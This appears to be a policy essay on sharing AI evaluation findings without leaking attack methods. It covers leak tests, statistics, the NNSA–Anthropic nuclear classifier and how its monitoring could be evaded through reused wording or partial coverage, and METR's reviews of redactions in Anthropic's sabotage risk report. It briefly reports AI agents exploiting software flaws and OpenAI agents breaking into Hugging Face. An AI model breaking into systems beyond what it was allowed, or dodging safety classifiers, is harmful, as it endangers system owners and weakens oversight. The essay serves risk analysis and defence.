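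Anthropic ran all these tests on its own model, but outside researchers checked a similar result. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview, given the flawed version and the fix, took full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

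A repair to M would reveal less than a software fix, because M runs on the developer's servers and customers never see what changed inside it. But if the developer keeps selling the old version, customers can send both versions the same requests and compare the answers. The developer can prevent this by withdrawing the old version on the day of the repair.

### Comparing and pooling copies

Two versions of a report can reveal more than either one alone. If the institute sends out a draft and then a corrected version without one phrase, anyone with both can see which phrase the institute was worried about. The same happens if a public report leaves out a sentence that appears in the version for deployers.

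Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, measured how much comparing the flawed and fixed versions of a program helps an AI agent exploit it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, exploited 2 of 20 programs when it had only the flawed version, and 5 of 20 when it also had the fixed one. With so few programs, chance could easily produce that gap. However, the records of the attempts show that the comparison sometimes led the agent straight to the flaw and sometimes helped it abandon a wrong lead.

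Recipients can also pool their copies. Suppose the institute tells companies that run agents about one feature of the attack and tells companies that host models about another. Each group can narrow the 200 approaches to 20, but together they can narrow them to 2. To avoid this, the institute should write the fullest version first and make every other version by removing material from it. Pooling would then reveal nothing that isn't in the fullest version.

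### The news that it can be done

Even if a report doesn't narrow an attacker's search, it can help him by making him more confident that the search will succeed. Suppose he thinks there is only a 5% chance that any of the 200 approaches works on M. If he tries them all, he will spend 201 hours on average if one works and 400 if none does. That comes to about 390 hours for a 5% chance of success, or 7,800 hours per success, so he will probably look for an easier target. If the report raises his estimate to 80%, the figure falls to about 300 hours per success. This 26-fold reduction is larger than the one he would get from cutting 200 approaches to 20.

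The news makes much less difference to an attacker who already believed that one of the approaches would work. It may also affect AI agents. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of 898 known software flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a flaw couldn't be exploited. An agent that had read about someone else's success would have less reason to stop.

The two-hour minimum in the software company's report is a small example of this problem, because an attacker who reads it also learns not to give up after one hour.

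### Setting up a leak test

In a leak test, one group gets the report, a control group gets only public facts, and both try to reproduce the evaluator's result. For M, both groups would attack the same kind of simulated network, with equal skills, time and budgets. A similar test can check whether a report reveals secrets other than methods. GAO could have used one to find out whether readers could identify its unnamed platforms.

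The control group is necessary because some testers would succeed without the report. Each group should include testers using the strongest AI models available, since attackers will have them too. Safety filters on those models would make the report look safer than it is. In *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's default filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, but someone using an open-weight model wouldn't face them.

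The institute should fix the time limit in advance and record how long each success took. If every tester had 400 hours, both groups in the earlier example would succeed, and the final score would not show the difference between 201 and 21 hours. Each AI agent should also make several attempts. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 found about 16% of the web flaws in an average run but 28% across three runs.

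Testers may reach the target without using the evaluator's method. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of *ExploitGym*'s targets but used the intended flaw in only 120. The institute should count every success, because any of them could do harm, and separately record which ones used the secret method. A tester who names the right weakness shouldn't count as successful until the attack works, because a model that always reports a flaw will sometimes be right. When Fort gave six models a repaired version of the faulty code, only one recognised in all three runs that the repaired code was safe.

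The test needs strict containment because anyone who succeeds learns how to carry out the attack. The testers should work on an isolated network, agree to keep their results secret and leave their records with the institute. Wijayadi and colleagues disabled web search in their experiments and limited outside traffic to the AI models and a few software repositories. They also read the agents' records, because an agent that can attack a target can attack the test system too.

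This kind of test doesn't measure the effect of the news itself, because asking the control group to reproduce a result already tells them it is possible. To measure that effect, the institute could offer testers several models to attack, show the report to only some of the testers, and compare how much time each group spends on M.

*CyberGym* and *AgentCyberRange* vary the information an agent gets about software flaws, but neither tests a sanitised report on an AI model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises considering what readers could infer, but doesn't provide a test. Someone may have run such a test without publishing it. Publishing that a report failed would show attackers that it is worth studying.

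### Why 6 of 10 against 2 of 10 is not a pass

Suppose 6 of the 10 testers with the report reproduce the result, and 2 of the 10 in the control group do. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, asks how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the report made no difference. Call the number of successes in the report group X. With 8 successes among 20 testers,

P(X = 6) = C(10,6) × C(10,2) / C(20,8) = 210 × 45 / 125,970 ≈ 0.075,

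where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the chances of 7 and 8 successes gives about 0.085. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to p ≈ 0.17, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The test was too small for the institute to conclude that the report is safe. Even if the report really raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a test with 10 people per group would produce a significant result only about 25% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 67 percentage points, so the report may have had no effect or may have made the attack far easier. The best single estimate is still that the report tripled the success rate. If 30 testers per group had produced the same percentages, with 18 successes against 6, p would be about 0.003.

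The institute should decide before the test how large an increase it could accept, and pass the report only if the whole interval lies below that limit. This takes many attempts. Even if every attempt made with the report fails, ruling out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts. AI agents can make that many cheaply, but 59 failures by one agent are weak evidence of what a different agent or a person could do.

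### What to do with a report that fails

The first step is to cut the phrase that gives the method away. To find it, the institute can give testers versions of the report with different sentences removed. These testers must be new, because the earlier ones have already read the phrase. If deployers need the phrase, as they do the two-hour minimum, the institute has to weigh the leak against what deployers would lose without it.

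The institute could instead limit who receives the report. Suppose the report raises an attacker's chance of success by 40 percentage points, and a success would cost other firms 20 million euros. If one attacker tries, publishing the report would cost those firms an expected 8 million euros. If the institute sends it only to the software company, with a 1% chance of a leak, the expected cost falls to 80,000 euros. The company expects to gain 350,000 euros from monitoring its agent, which is more than the expected cost of sending it the report but less than that of publishing it, so the institute should send the report without publishing it. With 100 such recipients, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, so the institute should send the full version only to firms that need it.

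The institute could also delay the report until M is repaired, as Carlini and colleagues did with details of unrepaired flaws. But if the company's gain is spread evenly over the three months before the repair, each week of delay costs it about 27,000 euros. After the repair, the report would no longer be useful to the company as a warning.

Fixing the problem first works best when the developer can do it quickly and for everyone at once. In the Firefox cases that Xiao and colleagues studied, fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in public code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates. M's developer can do better by repairing the model on its own servers before anyone announces the flaw. If M were an open-weight model, this wouldn't work, and the institute would have to rely mainly on cutting material from the report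 and limiting who receives it.

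## Passing on a safeguard in place of the finding

Besides cutting the report or limiting who receives it, the institute could arrange for the software company to get a safeguard that detects or blocks the attack. The company would have some protection without learning how the attack works, much as people run antivirus software without knowing what the viruses do.

The best-documented attempt to share a safeguard instead of a finding is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. The NNSA knows which questions would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude and has to protect their privacy. They built the classifier without the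 NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic handing over users' conversations.

### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings.

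Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the staff used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic then had to test the classifier. Using real conversations would have compromised users' privacy, and using NNSA's most realistic examples might have exposed classified information. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two repeated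 the cycle.

The synthetic prompts allowed each side to use the other's knowledge. NNSA could say that a prompt was concerning without explaining why, and Anthropic could show how its classifier behaved without revealing what any customer had written. If a real conversation later puzzled Anthropic's staff, they could write a synthetic one that raised the same question and ask NNSA about that.

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic and announced the project in August 2025. It also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

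### What the accuracy figures imply

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic didn't give the mix of prompts, but these figures are enough to work it out. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning,

0.948c + 1 × (1 − c) = 0.962, so c = 0.038/0.052 ≈ 0.73.

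About 73% of the test prompts were therefore concerning (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

Eighty is a small number on which to base a claim of no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of getting through 80 benign prompts without one is (1 − f)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when

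f = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

The test therefore rules out a false-alarm rate above about 3.7% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 2% or 3% is still compatible with the result. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts to rule out a rate above 0.1%. A model can easily write that many, but someone at NNSA would have to check the labels.

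The figures may overstate the classifier's performance for another reason. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. If the final test included prompts that had guided earlier refinements, new prompts would probably produce more errors.

Axios had to correct its story, which first said that the 5.2% of harmful prompts the classifier missed were harmless conversations it had wrongly flagged. Anyone who passes on a safeguard should state both error rates in full sentences, with the number of prompts behind each. Overall accuracy is much less useful because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. For example, a classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have been 73% accurate.

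### From test prompts to real traffic

Concerning conversations are far rarer in real traffic than in the test. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 1,000 are about nuclear matters and 10 of those are concerning. A program that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.999% accurate but would miss all 10.

At the test's detection rate, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the concerning conversations. If its false-alarm rate on the 990 harmless nuclear conversations were 3.7%, it would also flag about 37 of those, and only about one flag in five would be genuine. A false-alarm rate of just 0.1% on the other 999,000 conversations would add 999 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would then be genuine. The test provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate on other subjects if, as seems likely, its benign prompts were mostly about harmless nuclear topics.

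Anthropic reports that after the classifier was deployed, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. The company gives no numbers, so outsiders can't calculate the actual false-alarm rate. These errors are consistent with the test result, which didn't rule out false alarms. But the 3.7% limit holds only for conversations like the benign test prompts, and a burst of news brings in many that may be quite different. If the news made harmless nuclear conversations ten times as common, the 37 false alarms in the example would become about 370 even if the classifier got no worse.

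Anthropic dealt with the false alarms by adding a second step, called hierarchical summarization, that reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events. A second step like this makes a fairly high false-alarm rate tolerable, because most mistakes lead only to another review. If the classifier blocked conversations as soon as it flagged them, it might stop a nuclear engineering student from getting help with coursework.

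The 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed also matter more if it blocks than if it monitors. Suppose someone holds ten concerning conversations, and the classifier has an independent 5.2% chance of missing each one. If it blocks what it catches, the chance that at least one conversation gets through is 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 41%. If it only alerts staff, it will almost certainly flag at least one of the ten. But the misses wouldn't really be independent, because a person who found wording that the classifier missed could use it again.

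Monitoring only part of the traffic makes the classifier much less effective. If Anthropic checked a random 10% of conversations, the chance of flagging at least one of the ten would drop to about 63%, and a person who needed only one conversation would go unflagged more than 90% of the time.

Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is weak. In its example, the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better than a test they had prepared for, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and someone who wanted to avoid attention would be more careful.

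### What the deployer still can't know

A company that receives a classifier doesn't know what the indicators leave out. NNSA could list only indicators it was able to share, so it may have omitted the most revealing ones. The accuracy test wouldn't expose the gap, because the test prompts came from NNSA's examples too. If the indicators covered only 80% of the dangerous topics and the classifier caught nothing outside them, it would detect about 76% of concerning conversations in practice while still scoring 94.8% in the test. NNSA could help by stating roughly how much of its concern the list covers, even if it couldn't name the missing topics.

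The classifier also doesn't show how dangerous the model was. NNSA may have found that Claude could give serious help with a weapon, or it may have found very little and built the safeguard as a precaution. A company that deploys Claude would want to know which, because that affects how much it should spend on its own safeguards and how worried it should be about conversations the classifier misses.

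Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier had much to block. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The argument has some force, but a model could still help by finding and combining public information that a beginner would struggle to use. NNSA's red-teaming presumably gave the agency a good idea of whether Claude could do this. Because the results are secret, the public cannot tell whether the classifier solves a real problem.

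### Whether the safeguard gives the secret away

The US government has published a list of warning signs for nuclear secrets, even though such a list can reveal something about what it protects. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) helps officials who review old documents to spot nuclear information that may still be classified. It includes a warning that it won't help them determine what is classified. Reviewers should always refer a document to the department if it contains certain terms. Other terms matter only in a certain context, and a reviewer who is unsure of the context should refer the document.

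The list can be public because it is broad. It mixes sensitive subjects with many harmless ones, so a reader can't easily tell which are which. Reviewers therefore refer many documents that contain no secrets, which is acceptable because a specialist with the right clearance then reads them. An AI company doesn't usually have such a specialist. If NNSA gives the company a broad list, the classifier will raise more false alarms, but a narrow and accurate list would reveal more about the secret. NNSA's red-teaming also informed its indicators, so they might hint at where Claude had been most helpful.

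The classifier can leak information in a similar way if people can see its verdicts. Someone who sent it enough prompts could learn roughly which subjects NNSA worries about, though knowing that a question matters doesn't reveal the answer. Silent monitoring reveals much less than blocking, because the user never sees a verdict. The risk is greatest if other companies get their own copies, since anyone who obtained a copy could test prompts on it without limit or supervision. It would be safer but slower for Anthropic to share the procedure and let each developer ask NNSA for the indicators.

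### What has happened since

No other developer seems to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built its own version with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. The software may be easy to implement, but a company building its own version would also need NNSA's indicators and some time from NNSA's experts.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops with nuclear security experts that focused on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The experts thought it was hard to assess the risks of weapons development without classified information, so the Forum focused on physical and cyber security instead. The report mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but doesn't report that any member has adopted Anthropic's. It also argues that the main obstacle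 for a malicious actor is getting the material, rather than the knowledge. If so, a classifier that looks for questions about weapons design would miss much of the important misuse, such as someone using a model to plan a theft.

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology. Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier on its own servers whatever the review's outcome, but without NNSA there would be nobody with access to the secrets to update the indicators or check the labels for newer models.

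Some joint testing continued elsewhere in the government. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that the company and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in sensitive government systems. The story doesn't mention NNSA, but it describes a much blunter way to act on a danger without publishing the finding. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two latest models, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic said the government's security concern didn't justify the measure. A classifier, even one with many false alarms, would have let most customers keep working.

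Developers can also work with government secrets through staff who have security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI said some of its researchers with clearances would advise the laboratories on AI safety. Cleared staff can discuss a classified finding with the people who made it, but they can't explain it to colleagues without clearance. A company that wanted to build a safeguard would therefore probably still need something like NNSA's list.

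Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department evaluate their models before release (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). These tests could lead to shared safeguards, but companies further downstream may never learn the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government's framework for reviewing new models was confidential, and that neither the government nor the developers had to publish the results or say who had taken part.

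Classifiers are common in other fields. In 2025 Anthropic described using them to block dangerous requests in real time while exempting some users, which can spare legitimate researchers from false alarms. It also protects its recent models against chemical and biological misuse. But Anthropic doesn't say that a government agency supplied secret indicators for these safeguards, so they aren't evidence that the NNSA approach has spread.

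### A detector for M

In the fictional case, M's developer already has the search patterns for the attack. It could build a detector from them and run it on its own servers, so that the software company's agent stops whenever the detector raises an alarm. The company would never see the patterns. With an open-weight model, an attacker could leave the detector out.

Suppose the detector costs the company 10,000 euros to connect, and each false alarm costs 100 euros in staff time. The agent handles 6,000 fault reports in the three months before the repair. If the developer has tested the detector on 80 harmless reports with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. That would mean 222 false alarms and a total cost of about 32,000 euros.

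If the capability is real, the company stands to lose about 1 million euros over those three months. A detector that averted 70% of that loss would be worth its cost if the company thought the chance of the capability being real was above about 5%. Having its own staff monitor the agent would be worth the cost only above 10%. A cheap safeguard can therefore protect a company that doesn't much believe the warning.

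At the company's actual estimate of 80%, the detector would have an expected gain of about 528,000 euros, compared with 350,000 for monitoring. But it beats monitoring only if it averts more than about 48% of the loss, so the company needs to know how well it works. The developer could run it on the evaluator's records of the 9 successful attacks and report how many it caught. If it caught all nine, the company could be 95% confident that it detects more than 72% of attacks of the same kind. But all nine used the evaluator's method, and an attacker who used a different one might not set off the detector.

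## How far to trust a report that cannot be checked, and what a reviewer adds

The earlier calculations assumed that the software company was 80% sure the institute was right about M. The company didn't see the test and can't repeat it without the method, so it needs some other reason to be that sure. It can start by asking whether the institute would have sent the same warning if M were harmless. If it probably would have, the warning gives the company very little reason to believe that M is dangerous.

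### Claims that cost nothing to make

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much an adviser can convey when nobody can check the adviser's claims and lying carries no penalty. They found that the adviser can convey less as the adviser's interests move away from the listener's, and nothing once the gap is large enough.

Their model fits the institute fairly well. Suppose the danger from M is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company wants its level of precaution to match that number. The institute also cares about the company's clients, so it wants 0.1 more precaution than the company does. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the level it wants. If the company believed any figure it received, the institute would report 0.1 more than the true figure. The company would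 expect this and subtract 0.1, so the institute would add more, and so on until the company couldn't believe any exact figure.

A cruder message can still work. The institute can say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The company responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the institute would like a precaution level of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. If the institute wanted b more precaution than the company, the boundary would be at 1/2 − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches 1/4. For b of 1/4 or more, the institute would always say "high" and the company would learn nothing.

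The company and the institute disagree in roughly this way. The company's threshold for restricting its agent was 25%, but the institute, which counts the losses of clients and strangers, would want it to act at 12.5%. When the true probability lies between the two, the institute has a reason to exaggerate. A manager who knows this may discount the warning even when the institute is honest.

An institute usually risks some of its credibility when it issues a warning. If someone discovers that it invented nine successes, few people will believe its next warning. This is a good reason to trust specific claims more than vague ones, since specific claims are easier to check. M's developer might be able to check "9 of 20 attempts with the safeguards on" against its own logs, but nobody could ever show that "may pose a high risk" was false.

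### When silence is informative

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify any disclosure. Suppose five developers have run the same break-in test, and their models succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of attempts. Customers who see no results assume the average, 40%, so the developers at 0% and 20% gain by publishing. The other three now average 60%, so the developer at 40% publishes too. The last two average 70%, so the developer at 60% publishes. Only the developer at 80% stays silent, and customers can infer that it had the worst result.

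This reasoning holds only if customers can verify the results and know that every developer has results, and if publishing has little downside for the developer. None of these conditions is reliably met for dangerous-capability evaluations. A deployer often doesn't know whether anyone ran a test, and it can't verify a result whose method is secret. A developer with a good result may also stay silent because explaining the test would help attackers.

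When some developers stay silent for good reasons, developers with something to hide can stay silent without standing out. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a dangerous model. If only those 20 stayed silent, silence would prove that a developer's model was dangerous. If half of the other 80 also stayed silent, only a third of the 60 silent developers would have a dangerous model. A reviewer who can see the hidden results could tell the two groups apart without publishing the details.

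### Who gains from a false alarm

A developer usually loses sales if customers think its model is dangerous, so its reassurances deserve more suspicion than its admissions. But a developer might also want investors to think its model is unusually powerful, and it can gain from warnings about a competitor. Fort's company, for example, sells a product that competes with Mythos Preview, so his evidence that cheaper models can do some of the same work calls for a little caution.

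Outside evaluators also have mixed motives, because an alarming finding brings them attention, and perhaps funding, but they rely on developers for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

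Government officials will probably get more blame for failing to predict an attack than for issuing an unnecessary warning, so they have a reason to warn too often. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed also has a reason to say less about their models and more about foreign ones.

A deployer should ask which way a source is likely to be biased before deciding how much to discount its claims. If an evaluator depends on a developer and still publishes a serious criticism of the developer's model, that criticism deserves more weight than the same criticism from a competitor.

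### What one warning is worth to the software company

Suppose the company thought, before it heard from the institute, that there was a 5% chance that an attacker could use M against its clients. Suppose also that the institute issues a warning 90% of the time if a danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, 50 dangers would be real, and the institute would warn about 45 of them. It would also issue 190 false warnings in the other 950 cases. The chance that a given warning is genuine is therefore

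P(real | warning) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%.

This probability is below the 25% threshold, so the company shouldn't take away its agent's passwords, even though the warning has almost quadrupled the estimated probability of danger. Monitoring would still make sense, because its threshold is only 10%.

Now suppose an outside reviewer reads the institute's file before the warning goes out, and stops enough mistakes to cut the false-warning rate from 20% to 5%. The institute would still issue 45 genuine warnings but only 47 or 48 false ones:

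P(real | warning) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%.

The company should now take the passwords away, since the full restriction beats monitoring when the probability is above 40%.

Even a good reviewer doesn't make the company 80% sure that the danger is real. Starting from 5%, the company would need a false-warning rate of about 1.2% to be that sure. The company could also look for separate evidence, such as by asking M's developer whether it is working on a repair. If developers are at least 4.2 times as likely to say yes when the danger is real as when it isn't, a yes would raise the company's confidence from 49% to at least 80%. That ratio seems plausible, because a developer has little reason to admit to a fault that doesn't exist.

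### What the numbers assume

Nobody has measured how often an AI institute issues false warnings, and the 19% estimate depends heavily on the inputs. The institute's warning alone would push the probability past the 25% threshold if the prior were 7% instead of 5%, or if the false-warning rate were below about 14%. The company can't know its own prior or the institute's error rate that precisely, so it shouldn't treat 19% as safely below the threshold.

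The example also assumes that the reviewer stops only false warnings. If the reviewer stopped a third of the genuine ones too, the chance that a warning is genuine would fall from 49% to 39%, and the institute would fail to warn about 20 of the 50 real dangers instead of 5.

The reviewer must be able to catch mistakes that the institute missed. If the scoring software counted failed attacks as successes, a reviewer who read only the scores would make the same mistake as the institute, and their signature would add little assurance.

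Finally, the calculation treats the report only as a yes or no, so it ignores some evidence in the report's details. If the report describes settings that match the company's product and a fault that the company's engineers find plausible, the company can reasonably assign a higher probability.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a detailed review of this kind, titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic's report concerns the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or systems of its own accord. The review covers both the report's argument and Anthropic's cuts to the public version.

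On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft, including its proposed redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. It asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March.

METR judged the redactions by four tests, which a reviewer could adapt for the institute's report on M:

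| Test | What METR asked | What a reviewer could ask about M |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Is anything missing besides the method, the test network and the scoring rules? |
| Justification | Are the published reasons for the redactions sound? | Would the method really help attackers, and could the developer really train to the test? |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Could the institute tell deployers more without giving attackers much help? |
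| Materiality | Does anything removed bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Would anything removed change the finding, or what a deployer should do about it? |

METR found five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", although METR thought one of these was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. The fifth was labelled as public safety, and METR would have added operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk. However, Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

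METR's account of the redactions is more useful than the developer's own explanation. State law makes developers justify some of their redactions, but readers can't check a justification without seeing the passage. METR had seen all five redacted passages and could tell readers that they had little influence on its conclusions.

The tests can also lead to changes in a report's text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied the same four tests to an earlier report. METR thought that some redacted details about differences between models were important to its conclusions, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report included a summary, and METR agreed that the details themselves should stay secret.

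The materiality test for M would have to be broader. METR asked whether the missing passages affected its disagreements with the report, but a deployer also needs to know whether missing details would affect its decision. If the attack on M worked only when the model had a particular tool, leaving this out would needlessly worry companies whose agents don't have the tool, even though the finding would still be true.

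METR's readers still had to take some things on trust. Anthropic privately gave METR information that was not in its report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included it. Some of this information persuaded METR to drop or soften criticisms. METR marked where this happened, so readers can at least see which of its judgements rest on evidence they don't have.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants such checks before publication to be limited to redactions.

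METR published separate reviews of the February and March drafts of Anthropic's report. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the March review. METR recommends the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the March review, readers would have thought METR had found less to criticise.

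### Four companies and no veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

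A "redaction summary statement" near the top says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to add and gives readers some assurance about passages they can't see. An intermediary could easily do the same. Its statement on M might read: "We have seen the full file. Nothing removed from this report would change the finding or our advice to companies that let M run commands."

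The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

But any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company could have read a damaging private report and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Readers can't learn anything from a company's absence, because it may have left, refused to take part or never received an invitation. In the example of the five developers, the one at 80% could have withdrawn and not appeared on the list.

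METR acknowledges other limits. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. To keep good working relationships, METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

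METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR gained nothing by admitting this, which makes its other statements more believable. Readers can also infer from the admission which omissions to expect. The report is decent evidence about the four companies as a group, but weak evidence that any one of them had nothing embarrassing to hide.

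METR had less freedom in its next work for one of the four, a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

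### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking it on 5 October, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

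The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially with evaluators working inside their offices. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two developers at once. This worry is reasonable, but to explain a risk, an evaluator may need the facts a developer most wants to hide from rivals.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. The public therefore has the least assurance about reports from new firms, whose work it also knows least well.

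OpenAI said it would redact confidential information from reports but wasn't seeking to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran from 21 July to 11 August on stricter terms. According to CNA, the two agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and OpenAI could make redactions that they weren't free to disclose.

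A public letter signed by more than 200 researchers sets out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Amodei and OpenAI took a similar position on findings in September. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as confidential and who decides. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so a developer that defines "confidential" broadly could block publication of findings without a formal veto.

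Developers can influence a report without any formal power over it. METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They told Reuters they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions.

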